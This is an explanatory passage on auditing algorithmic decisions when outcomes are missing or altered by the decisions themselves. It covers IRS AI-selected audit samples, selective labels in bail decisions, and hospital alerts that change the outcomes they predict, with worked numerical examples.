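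The simulated rules cannot reproduce the IRS's real algorithm, whose details are confidential. The actual disparity was also larger than the difference in wrongly claimed credits would imply, and Elzayn and colleagues found some evidence that errors are harder to predict from the available data for some groups than for others. But the comparison of the two aims does not depend on whom the IRS had chosen to audit. If the IRS switched to targeting total underreported tax, the audits of business income would take more work but also find more unpaid tax.

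### From 45,000 random audits to 1,500

A study like this would be much harder with recent research samples. The approximate sample sizes below come from *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Tax year | Returns in the research sample | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Random within groups |
| 2006 | 12,800 | Random within groups |
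| 2015 | 14,200 | Random within groups |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Limited to returns needed for estimates of wrongly paid credits |
| 2018 | 4,000 | Random within groups |
| 2019 | 8,000 | 4,000 by the old method, 4,000 with AI |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI Sample 1 only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 in AI Sample 1, 2,500 in AI Sample 2 |

The first drop was less severe than it looks, because from 2006 the IRS combined three years of audits into one estimate. The later cuts came after the agency's resources declined.

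The old method sorted returns into groups by characteristics such as reported income, self-employment and claimed credits, then drew at random from each group. The new method starts with similar groups, but AI models then score each return by its predicted risk of non-compliance and how much an audit might change the tax owed. To draw AI Sample 1, the IRS forms subgroups by how much it might learn from the returns about new or rarely seen kinds of non-compliance, and picks at random within each subgroup. Every return has some chance of selection. This random selection resembles Eva's exploration at the Greek border, except that the IRS also needs the results to represent the whole population.

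For AI Sample 2, the IRS ranks the remaining returns by the likelihood of a large tax change and selects from the higher-ranked ones. If lower-ranked returns have no chance of selection, the sample breaks the positivity condition, just as a fixed threshold does. Suppose examiners find errors in 20% of the 1,500 returns in the first sample and 60% of the 2,500 in the second. Pooling the two would give an error rate of 45%, which describes only the mixture of samples. Only the first sample can represent all taxpayers, once each return is weighted by its probability of selection, because the second covers only the kinds of return its rule could pick.

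Only 1,500 of the 4,000 returns in the 2021 sample can therefore be used for an unbiased estimate without a model. At 1,500 a year, the IRS would need 48 years to collect the 72,000 random audits that Elzayn and colleagues used. The loss is greatest for particular groups, such as claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit. The research sample used to include more than 2,500 of them each year and now includes fewer than 500. If 30% of claimants made an error, the 95% margin of error in a simple random sample would grow from about two percentage points to at least four. If the AI models group returns better, they could recover some of that precision, but IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the overall estimate less certain.

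The IRS dropped the old method after tax year 2019, before it had the audit results to compare it with the new one. In October 2024 it wrote an evaluation plan, according to the list of follow-up actions for GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). The plan covers how many audits end without a change, how large the changes are, and how closely the number of no-change audits matches the models' predictions. In May 2025, officials said work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities.

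Most of these criteria would suit operational audits better. A research sample needs to include honest taxpayers in known proportions, so a lower no-change rate does not show that it measures non-compliance more accurately. A more useful test would compare an estimate of total underreporting from the 1,500 returns in AI Sample 1 for 2019 with an estimate from the 4,000 returns drawn by the old method for the same year. Chance could still hide a moderate difference between samples of this size. This comparison is possible only for 2019, because the IRS did not draw both samples in any other year.

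### Evasion that examiners overlook

Random selection gives examiners a representative sample of returns, but they can still miss unreported income on the returns they examine. IRS research has found that examiners differ in how much they detect. The agency corrects for this with detection-controlled estimation, which estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found on every return.

In a simplified example, three examiners each audit 15 similar returns from sole proprietors, people who run a business in their own name. They find averages of $2,000, $1,200 and $1,000 of unreported tax per return, for an overall average of $1,400. If the returns are alike and the first examiner is better at the job, the other two missed a lot, and the estimate should rise 43%, to $2,000 per return. The real method makes such adjustments separately for different items on the return and allows for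 other differences between returns. It generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the item.

GAO reports that for tax years 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For sole proprietors' income, the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion. Nearly half of the total for individuals is therefore money that no examiner found.

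The true figure could be higher, because the adjustment leaves out any kind of evasion that even the best examiner misses. In one trial, the IRS had its usual examiners and specialists in very wealthy taxpayers independently review returns with more than $30 million of income. The two groups generally identified different potential problems. The trial compared what they proposed to look into rather than final audit results, but it suggests that the usual examiners overlook problems that specialists would pursue. Complex partnerships and offshore accounts present similar difficulties.

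The true figure could also be lower. An examiner who wrongly disallows legitimate deductions appears unusually good at finding evasion, and the method then raises everyone else's results to match that examiner's mistakes. The estimate could also be too high if managers give the most suspicious returns to their best examiners for reasons that do not appear in the data, because part of the apparent difference in skill would then be a difference between taxpayers. With only 15 returns per examiner, luck also affects how skilled each one appears.

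The IRS has no easy way to tell which errors dominate. Officials told GAO that they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice to see what a second examiner would find. The IRS could still have two examiners review the same file independently, as in the trial with wealthy taxpayers, or check whether the adjustment is stable from year to year and related to examiners' experience. Smaller samples make the adjustment harder because fewer examiners will have audited 15 comparable returns. The IRS may fill the gap with operational audits, but this would bring selection bias back into a method meant to correct for what examiners miss.

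Undetected income also matters for the racial disparity study, which relied on what examiners found in random audits. If examiners miss business income more often than wrongly claimed credits, as the large adjustment for sole proprietors suggests, claimants with business income owed even more than the study recorded. That would strengthen the case that targeting total unpaid tax would shift audits towards them.

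### Recovering money and measuring evasion with the same audits

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether a single set of audits could both recover money and measure evasion. They tested several methods on the results of random audits for tax years 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, a method could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns. It could train on the results of its audits only after a delay, so its selections for 2008 could use only results from 2006. All methods selected returns at random in the first two years. The researchers compared how much revenue each method found and how accurately it estimated average underreporting across all returns. They repeated the test on 20 overlapping subsets of the data.

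The greedy method audits the returns with the highest predicted adjustment. A second method does the same with 90% of its audits and chooses the other 10% at random. A third, like Eva, favours cases whose prediction is uncertain. All three can use a prediction model to estimate underreporting among unaudited taxpayers.

The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, gives riskier returns a higher chance of an audit but keeps the choice random. It first predicts the adjustment $\hat r$ for each return and transforms it, for example into $e^{\alpha \hat r}$. A low $\alpha$ makes the transformed scores similar, so that audits are spread widely, while a high $\alpha$ concentrates them on the riskiest returns. The method then sorts returns with similar scores into bins. If $\lambda_h$ is the average score in bin $h$, each draw comes from that bin with probability

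$$q_h = \frac{\lambda_h}{\sum_{k} \lambda_k}.$$

Within a bin, every return has the same chance. The method therefore knows each return's probability of an audit and can estimate the total by inverse probability weighting. In this invented example, it spreads 600 audits over 10,000 returns:

| Bin | Returns | Average score | Expected audits | Chance of an audit | Returns each audit stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
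| High risk | 1,000 | 0.6 | 360 | 36% | 2.8 |
| Medium risk | 3,000 | 0.3 | 180 | 6% | 16.7 |
| Low risk | 6,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 1% | 100 |

If one of the 60 audited low-risk returns understates tax by $5,000, it adds $500,000 to the estimated total. With a higher alpha, perhaps only six low-risk returns would be audited, and the same return would add $5 million. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would vary much more from one sample to the next. Setting a minimum audit probability for each bin limits this variation but reduces revenue somewhat.

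The next table gives the main results. Bias is the average difference between a method's estimates and the true value, and spread is the standard deviation of its estimates. Both are given as a percentage of the true value. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Method | Revenue found | Bias | Spread | Typical total error | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
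| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 19% | 36.5% |
| Favouring uncertain returns | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 18% | 38.6% |
| 10% random, estimate from a model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random audits alone | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 31% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for less spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 25% | 38.3% |
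| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 15% | 53.1% |

Every targeted method found more than three times as much revenue as random audits, and the differences among the targeted methods could be due to chance. The greedy method did surprisingly well, perhaps because the population changed each year and the model's errors led it to audit a variety of returns. Henderson and colleagues warn that this may not be enough in a larger population. Favouring uncertain returns hardly reduced the bias. It led to more audits of people with high incomes, for whom predictions were least accurate, without finding more money.

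Adaptive Bin Sampling removed the bias, but its estimates were often far from the truth in individual tests. Replacing a tenth of the greedy audits with random ones and estimating from a model gave a typical total error of 10%. This was lower than with fully random audits because the model could reuse data from earlier years. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates unacceptable for many public purposes if they are not guaranteed to be unbiased.

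There is a good reason to insist on an unbiased estimate. An agency can calculate the spread from its sample and report it as a margin of error, but it cannot measure the bias. The researchers could do so only because they knew the results for every return. More audits would also reduce the spread, but not necessarily the bias. With only a few hundred audits a year, though, the researchers' figures show that the unbiased estimate would usually be less accurate than the biased one. It would make sense to publish both estimates and treat a large gap between them as a warning.

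The IRS's 2021 sample most resembles the method that chooses a share of audits at random, although its random share was much larger, at 1,500 of 4,000 audits. An estimate from AI Sample 1 alone avoids the bias. Adding AI Sample 2 through a model could reduce the spread, but the estimate would then depend on that model. The simulation can't show how well this would work, partly because it treated the examiners' findings as the truth.

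### Feeding audit results back into the models

Several of the newer models learn from tax returns without using audit results. One estimates each line of an individual return from the other lines and recommends the three most suspicious issues to the examiner. A large difference between the estimated and reported amounts is unusual but may be legal, so TIGTA advised the IRS in 2025 to use completed audits to improve the models. The models could then stop recommending issues that repeatedly lead to no correction and start flagging errors that examiners often find without a recommendation.

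Models could learn from audit results which anomalies matter, and Henderson and colleagues found that training on non-random audits as well as random ones improved predictions. But in their simulation, an algorithm chose the audits using only recorded data, whereas some real audits begin with a tip from an informant. If such tips are often right, a model trained on these audits may learn that ordinary-looking returns are risky, much as the heart models learned to associate a normal trace with high risk.

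Dropping an issue that rarely leads to corrections can also hide a later rise in errors. Suppose examiners check a deduction on 1,000 returns and correct it on 20. The model stops recommending it, examiners rarely check it, and tax advisers begin to exploit it. The records would then contain few errors involving this deduction even as they became more common. Examiners can add issues on their own initiative, which provides some protection, but only on returns the IRS has already chosen to audit.

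The advice is still worth following if the IRS limits what it infers from targeted audits. Those audits can help a model rank returns like the ones already audited, but the IRS should use random audits to determine how common each error is and whether a new version of the model works better than the old one. After an earlier GAO recommendation, the IRS also began reviewing a sample of large-partnership returns that its model had scored as having no risk. Errors found in those returns would directly show what the model misses, although examiners can overlook evasion there too.

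This approach depends on keeping the random sample independent of the models it checks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two other parts of the IRS now choose risk-based audits with an AI system that the agency originally built to help select returns for research. If that system underrates some kind of evasion, the risk-based audits will miss it, and a research sample based on the same scores may contain few examples. If every return has some chance of selection, no kind of evasion is ruled out of the sample, but a one-in-a-million chance would be of little use.

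Staff cuts threaten both kinds of audit. The IRS research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff, between January and May 2025. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would leave too little data to train or update models reliably. They also said the agency might not deploy one model for prioritizing audits because it may lack the staff to carry them out. The IRS started 30% fewer individual audits in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024, according to Treasury inspector figures cited by the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes.

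These changes may affect how honestly people report their income, but no current measurement can show whether they do. The tax gap is the difference between tax owed and tax paid on time, and the latest official projection put it at $696 billion for tax year 2022. Barry Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that this projection still relies on random audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. It adjusts the old audit results for later filing patterns but largely assumes that people comply as much as they did then, just as an outdated $\delta$ assumes that people still seek COVID-19 tests in the same way.

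The IRS acknowledges that its estimates are uncertain but does not publish a margin of error for them. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) does give a range, but only for the tax lost to deliberate fraud, which it puts at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. That range depends on assumptions about undetected fraud.

The IRS had planned to publish an updated tax gap estimate in autumn 2025 and to use a new method for estimating undetected evasion in a publication due in summer 2026. On 17 November 2026, the 2022 estimate was still the latest, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The $606 billion excludes tax that the IRS expects to collect later. None of the research audits chosen with AI has yet contributed to an official estimate.

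## Bail decisions: outcomes known only for people released

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Some courts give the judge an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. The court eventually finds out what a released defendant does, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

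When an algorithm and a judge disagree about bail, an auditor can check who was right only if the judge released the defendant. If the judge detained someone the algorithm would have released, there is no record of how that person would have behaved on release. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same gap at a company that made small loans. The company knew whether borrowers whom an AI system would have refused had repaid, but not whether applicants whom its loan officers refused would have. According to D'Amour, the term "selective labels" for such data comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which also uses bail as an example.

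Courts are unlikely to release defendants at random to learn the missing outcomes, the way the IRS audits some returns at random. But some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. Several of the methods below rely on those differences.

### Bounds on what the detained would have done

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and police rearrest 140 (20%) of those released. If the judges had released everyone, the overall rearrest rate would have been between 14%, if none of the 300 detained defendants had been rearrested, and 44%, if all of them had. These bounds hold without any assumption about how likely the detained defendants were to be rearrested.

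Further assumptions narrow the range. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write the unknown part as a single gap. Among defendants with recorded characteristics $x$, let $\pi(x)$ be the share released and $\mu_1(x)$ the rearrest rate of those released. Let $g(x)$ be the rate the detained would have had, minus $\mu_1(x)$. If everyone had been released, the rate would have been

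$$\mu^*(x) = \mu_1(x) + (1 - \pi(x))\,g(x).$$

The records supply everything except $g$, so the auditor has to decide which values of $g$ are believable. In the example:

| Assumption about detained defendants | Their rearrest rate, if released | Rate with everyone released |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 14% to 44% |
| At least as risky as those released | 20% to 100% | 20% to 44% |
| One to two times as risky | 20% to 40% | 20% to 26% |
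| Missing at random | 20% | 20% |

The third row is much more informative than the first only because someone chose the number two, and no one can confirm that choice from the bail records. An auditor can also work backwards and calculate how large the gap would have to be to change a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues did this with loan applications to an Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded differences between applicants, a credit score looked more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how strong those differences would have to be for the disparity to disappear. The reader still has to judge whether differences that strong are plausible. Lenders can also use such bounds when they retrain a model on their own records.

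A related outcome that is known for everyone can also narrow the range. A bank may be able to see whether the applicants it refused later defaulted on a credit card from another lender. Suppose 15% of them did, and card and loan outcomes match for 90% of people. Then between 5% and 25% of the refused applicants would have defaulted on the loan. The bank can measure the 90% only among applicants who got loans, so it has to assume the same rate holds for those it refused. A good substitute outcome is harder to find for bail, because jail prevents most of the behaviour that the substitute would have to measure.

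The assumption in the table's last row, missing at random, is the most convenient and probably the least believable. It would mean that judges reacted to nothing outside the recorded data that also predicts whether a defendant returns to court, such as how responsible the person seemed at the hearing. In *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) studied 165,055 cases of nonviolent offences in a large US city, with 64 recorded features of the charges and the defendant. Instead of assuming that outcomes were missing at random, they added an unrecorded trait to their model, let it influence both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour, and averaged over plausible strengths for both effects. In artificial datasets where they knew the truth, this method estimated a policy's effects fairly accurately.

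They also found that an algorithm can often rank defendants well even when its risk estimates are wrong. In the heart attack example, by contrast, selection reversed the ranking. That could also happen in bail if judges released people with long records only when there was an unusually good reason to trust them.

### Contraction, step by step

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with judges without guessing what detained people would have done. It starts with the most lenient judge, or a group of lenient judges. Suppose this judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and police rearrested 198 of those released.

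The algorithm scores those 900 people, and the auditor treats the 200 with the highest risk scores as detained. That leaves 700 people, the same number that the stricter judge in the first example released from 1,000 similar cases. The auditor then counts how many of these 700 people were rearrested. If the count is 105, compared with 140 for the stricter judge, the algorithm would have prevented 35 more rearrests with the same number of people in jail.

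Every outcome in this calculation is on record, because the algorithm only adds detentions to those the lenient judge already made. The method does not assume that outcomes are missing at random, so the judges may have reacted to a defendant's manner or to anything else. But it does assume that cases reach the judges as if at random. If the lenient judge worked a shift that brought in mostly minor offences, the 700 defendants released by the algorithm would look safe however it ranked them.

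The test also needs a lenient judge who releases nearly everyone. The lenient judge here had already detained 100 people, perhaps for good reasons that are not in the records. This helped the algorithm, which on its own would have released some of them. Suppose its own choice of 700 people included 20 of those 100, and police rearrested 101 of the other 680. Because nobody knows how many of the 20 would have been rearrested, the total would be between 101 and 121, still better than the stricter judge's 140. If its choice included 70 of the 100, and police rearrested 91 of the other 630, the total would be between 91 and 161, and the auditor could not tell whether the algorithm or the stricter judge did better. If the lenient judge had released 990 people, the missing outcomes would hardly matter.

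Contraction cannot show what would happen if a court released more people than its most lenient judge does. This limitation matters because the reason for considering an algorithm is often to reduce the number of people in jail.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied the method to arrests in New York City. They found that stricter judges did not simply add the next riskiest defendants to those whom lenient judges detained. If they had followed the algorithm's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime with roughly half as many additional detentions. ("Crime" in the main analysis means failing to appear in court.)

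The paper's best-known figures come from a separate simulation in which the algorithm decided every case again. It reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The algorithm released some people whom judges had detained, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in their outcomes from released defendants with similar records, which assumes that the outcomes are missing at random. They also checked how the results changed if detained people were riskier than their records suggested, but the contraction result is safer to rely on.

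### Judges as a natural experiment

Random assignment of cases also narrows the bounds. If three judges receive similar cases, the rearrest rate with everyone released should be the same for all three, so it has to lie within every judge's range:

| Per 1,000 cases | Released | Rearrested | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 700 | 140 | 14% | 44% |
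| Middle judge | 850 | 210 | 21% | 36% |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 198 | 19.8% | 29.8% |

Only rates between 21% and 29.8% fit all three rows. The upper limit comes from the lenient judge and the lower one from the middle judge, who released fewer people but chose them less well. D'Amour similarly notes that, when comparing algorithms with people, combining evidence from several decision-makers can give tighter bounds than Lakkaraju and colleagues' method of using only the most lenient one.

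Economists call the assignment of judges an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. It gives a single number instead of a range if we make a stronger assumption, that the lenient judge released everyone whom the strict judge would have released. The lenient judge released 200 more people than the strict judge and had 58 more rearrests, so under this assumption the rearrest rate among the additional 200 people is 58 divided by 200, or 29%.

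Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when this ratio applies to all defendants with the same recorded characteristics. Roughly, unrecorded details that the judges notice may affect a defendant's risk, or how differently the judges would treat that defendant, but the two effects must be unrelated. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong, and the example shows why. A rate of 29% among all 1,000 defendants would mean 290 rearrests if all were released. The lenient judge's 900 releases led to only 198, so the other 92 would have to come from the 100 people whom that judge detained.

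The ratio for the middle and lenient judges is even less believable. The lenient judge released 50 more people but had 12 fewer rearrests, which gives a rate of −24%. This can happen by chance if the judges have handled few cases. The judges may also differ in more than leniency, for instance if one is strict about drugs and the other about theft. Rambachan and colleagues think it particularly unlikely that one ordering of judges from strict to lenient holds for every defendant. Bounds do not require such an ordering. Chen and colleagues derive bounds for cases where an exact answer can't be found, and show how to train a model on them.

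### A trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether the judge saw the algorithm's advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, scores defendants on their age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. When the judge requires cash bail, no one can observe what the defendant would have done on a signature bond, even if the defendant pays and is released.

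Showing judges the recommendation made no significant difference to how often they decided correctly. The trial could establish this even though nobody knew how many defendants received cash bail unnecessarily. Because cases were assigned randomly, both groups should have included the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges correctly gave a signature bond to 600 such people in every 1,000 cases without the recommendation and to 580 with it, then 20 more per 1,000 must have received unnecessary cash bail with it. This comparison doesn't require knowing the total number of such people, just as the Swedish screening trial didn't require knowing the total number of cancers. It does assume that defendants did not know whether the judge had seen the recommendation, since knowing might have changed their behaviour.

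Whether the algorithm would do better with no judge at all is a harder question, because no group in the trial worked that way. The judges who did not see the recommendation decided as follows:

| | Algorithm recommends signature bond | Algorithm recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge requires cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Outcomes are known for the 195 defendants in the upper right and unknown for the 89 in the lower left. Suppose 10 of the 195 committed a violent crime, or about 5%, the overall rate in the trial. Following the algorithm would have put those 10 on cash bail, along with 185 people who did nothing violent. In the best case for the algorithm, none of the 89 would have committed a violent crime if released, and following it would have spared them all cash bail. Even then, the algorithm would have made 86 more errors than the judges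 in 943 cases (185 − 10 − 89).

Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated such bounds from the actual outcomes. They found that the algorithm alone would have required unnecessary cash bail considerably more often than the judges did, and that its overall error rate for violent crime would have been significantly higher. A large language model would also have done worse than the judges.

These error rates treat one unnecessary cash bail as equal to one violent crime by a released defendant. In the calculation above, the algorithm's best case has 10 fewer violent crimes and 96 more people on unnecessary cash bail. The algorithm could therefore be better if a violent crime is considered more than about ten times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail. Its recommendations also take account of missed court dates and nonviolent crime, so judging them on violent crime alone counts some sensible recommendations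 as mistakes.

Two differences between the Wisconsin and New York comparisons may explain why their results seem to conflict. The New York comparison used contraction, which makes the algorithm detain exactly as many people as the judges do. In Wisconsin, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of these cases, while the judges required it in 25%. It may have ranked defendants reasonably even though its threshold was too strict. The New York algorithm was also a machine-learning model fitted to local records, while the Wisconsin one used a short list of factors.

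### Cases that every expert decides the same way

Comparing judges does not help with defendants whom every judge would detain. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using the experts' agreement as evidence of the missing outcome. The method first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are known for everyone. If the predicted chance that a case's outcome will be observed is below a small threshold, such as 5%, the method records the experts' judgement as the true outcome. For bail, this would mean recording a defendant whom practically every judge would detain as someone who would have been rearrested.

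De-Arteaga and colleagues tried adding confident refusals to the data as negative outcomes, using calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years, and it was known only for reports that staff investigated. Adding the confident refusals made almost no difference to measured accuracy, because there were few of them. The researchers then changed the data so that there were many confident refusals, all of them correct. A model trained only on investigated reports now did badly on the refused ones, and testing it on investigated reports alone did not reveal this.

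The second experiment assumed that the experts were right, so it shows only what the method can do when they are. Experts can share a mistake, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. If every judge in a county overestimates the risk of homeless defendants and detains nearly all of them, the method will treat that belief as data. An auditor who tests an algorithm on those data will then count it as wrong when it disagrees with the judges. Judges may also agree for reasons unrelated to prediction. The paper mentions that defendants charged with murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release. When the law requires detention, the decision does not show what the judge expected the defendant to do.

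Even if the experts are right about the cases they agree on, the other cases still need a correction. De-Arteaga and colleagues use inverse probability weighting, which assumes that outcomes are missing at random. Their method therefore restores positivity, provided the experts can be trusted, but does not solve the problem of unrecorded information.

### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting needs a good model of who gets released. An auditor could instead predict the outcomes of detained defendants from those of released ones, which needs a good model of who gets rearrested. Doubly robust estimation uses both models and gives the right answer, apart from chance, if either one is correct. With $R_i$ equal to 1 if defendant $i$'s outcome $Y_i$ is known and 0 if not, $\hat\pi(X_i)$ the estimated chance of release and $\hat m(X_i)$ the predicted chance of rearrest, the estimated rate is

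$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat m(X_i) + \frac{R_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\bigr)\right].$$

The first term is a prediction for everyone. The second takes the prediction errors among released defendants and weights them so that they stand for the detained as well. Suppose the strict judge's 1,000 defendants fall into two groups:

| | Defendants | Released | Rearrested | Estimate if all released |
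|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few earlier arrests | 500 | 450 (90%) | 45 (10%) | 50 |
| Many earlier arrests | 500 | 250 (50%) | 95 (38%) | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 140 | 240 |

If the prediction model ignores earlier arrests and gives everyone a 20% risk, it predicts 200 rearrests. Among released defendants, it predicts 90 in the first group, where there were 45, and 50 in the second, where there were 95. Dividing the errors of −45 and +45 by the release rates of 0.9 and 0.5 gives −50 and +90. Adding these to 200 gives a corrected total of 240. If the prediction model is right and the release model is wrong, the errors within each group add up to zero, so the wrong weights don't change the total, which is again 240. If both models ignore earlier arrests, the estimate is 200.

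The method gives less protection than its name can suggest. Suppose judges detained the people with many earlier arrests who also seemed unreliable in court, and 60% of those detained, rather than 38%, would have been rearrested. The true total would be 295, but the estimate would stay at 240 however good both models were, because the method still assumes that outcomes are missing at random. Rambachan and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same technique to estimate the ends of a range instead of a single number. The technique was better justified in the Wisconsin trial because each judge's chance of seeing the recommendation was set at one half by design, so the model of that chance could not be wrong.

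A court that wants to adopt an algorithm from elsewhere has a second problem, because its defendants may differ from those in the original records. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends doubly robust estimation to correct for both problems. Suppose 80% of defendants in the new court have many earlier arrests, compared with 50% in the old court, which released half of that group. Each released defendant from the group then gets a weight of 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, where the 2 corrects for the old court's release rate and the 1.6 for the group's larger share of defendants in the new court. The algorithm's expected error rate in the new court therefore depends mostly on its errors on this group.

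On intensive care records, this estimate came closer to the true error rate in the new population than estimates that corrected for only one of the two problems. It assumes that outcomes are missing at random in the old court and that people with the same recorded characteristics behave alike in both courts. Ulichney and Coston point out that neither assumption can be tested directly with the available data. The second could easily fail for bail. If only the new court texts defendants to remind them of their hearings, people with the same recorded characteristics may miss court less often there.

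### Accuracy and fairness with missing outcomes

Regulators may also want to know whether a different algorithm could treat two groups more equally without becoming less accurate. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the best achievable combinations of fairness and accuracy, which they call the fairness-accuracy frontier. An algorithm is on the frontier if no alternative improves its accuracy for either group, or its fairness, without making another of these three worse.

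If outcomes are missing at random and everyone has some chance of release, the records determine a single frontier between accuracy and fairness, and a doubly robust method can estimate it. Without those assumptions, the researchers bound the frontier in one common case, where accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness means that both groups receive each decision equally often. Fairness in this sense depends only on the decisions, so missing outcomes do not affect it.

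Bounds alone can show that an existing algorithm needs replacing. Suppose judges released 90% of defendants with a certain kind of record, and police rearrested 5% of those released. Even if everyone they detained would have been rearrested, the rearrest rate for all such defendants would be 14.5%. An algorithm that detains them all is therefore wrong about at least 85.5% of them, and releasing them would reduce its errors whatever the missing outcomes are. If both groups include such people, the algorithm could release an equal share of each group and become more accurate without becoming less fair. Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that whenever the data show that an existing algorithm is not on the frontier, a single alternative is better in this way for every possible set of missing outcomes. Their October 2026 draft is theoretical, and they are still preparing applications to real data.

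## Hospital risk alerts that change the outcomes they predict

A hospital can usually record whether each patient fell ill, so an auditor of its risk alerts has few missing outcomes, whereas a court never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. However, doctors act on the alerts, and treatment changes the outcomes. This effect is called performativity, and it can make an accurate model look wrong.

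### An accurate model that seems to exaggerate

Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a serious infection, so 40 of them would fall ill without an alert. The alert prompts doctors to treat all 100, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 fall ill. In the recorded outcomes, the model appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of two.

If developers retrain the model on these records, it will learn that such patients have a 20% risk. If the hospital sends alerts only for predicted risks above 30%, the retrained model will not trigger alerts for these patients, and 40 of the next 100 will fall ill.

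The model also seems to rank patients less well. Suppose the hospital has another 900 patients, each with a 5% risk, who never trigger an alert. The model's AUROC would be 0.70 without any alerts but is 0.61 with them, because the high-risk group now contains a smaller share of the people who fall ill. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) points out that this bias grows the more a model improves patients' outcomes.

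An auditor has to distinguish the risk if no alert were given, which is 40% here, from the risk under present care, which is 20%. An audit of accuracy should compare the predictions with the risk without alerts, because that is what the model estimates. An audit of benefit needs both risks, because the difference between them corresponds to the 20 cases that the alerts prevented. The hospital's records directly show only the risk under present care, which is enough for planning next month's beds but not for either audit.

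### When a higher AUROC means harm

A model's accuracy can fall after launch because the model is helping patients, or rise because it is harming them. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) explain how in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a cancer centre gives all its end-stage patients radiotherapy to ease their symptoms, but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and stops treating patients with a poor prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

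Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60 survive six months with or without treatment, and 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survive six months with treatment and 20 without it. A model predicts that the patients with fast-growing tumours will die. If the hospital then stops treating them, 20 more patients die within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because those deaths match its predictions.

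Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in simple cases like this one:

| Change in treatment | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|
| From nobody to high-risk patients only | harm | benefit |
| From everybody to high-risk patients only | benefit | harm |
| From nobody to patients with a good prognosis only | benefit | harm |
| From everybody to patients with a good prognosis only | harm | benefit |

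The infection alerts belong in the first row and the radiotherapy in the last. The table assumes that a single yes-or-no characteristic determines the prediction, that doctors previously treated everybody or nobody, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Hospitals rarely meet these conditions, and AUROC can also fall because a model works badly on new patients. The table is therefore more useful as a warning against relying on AUROC alone than as a test for harm.

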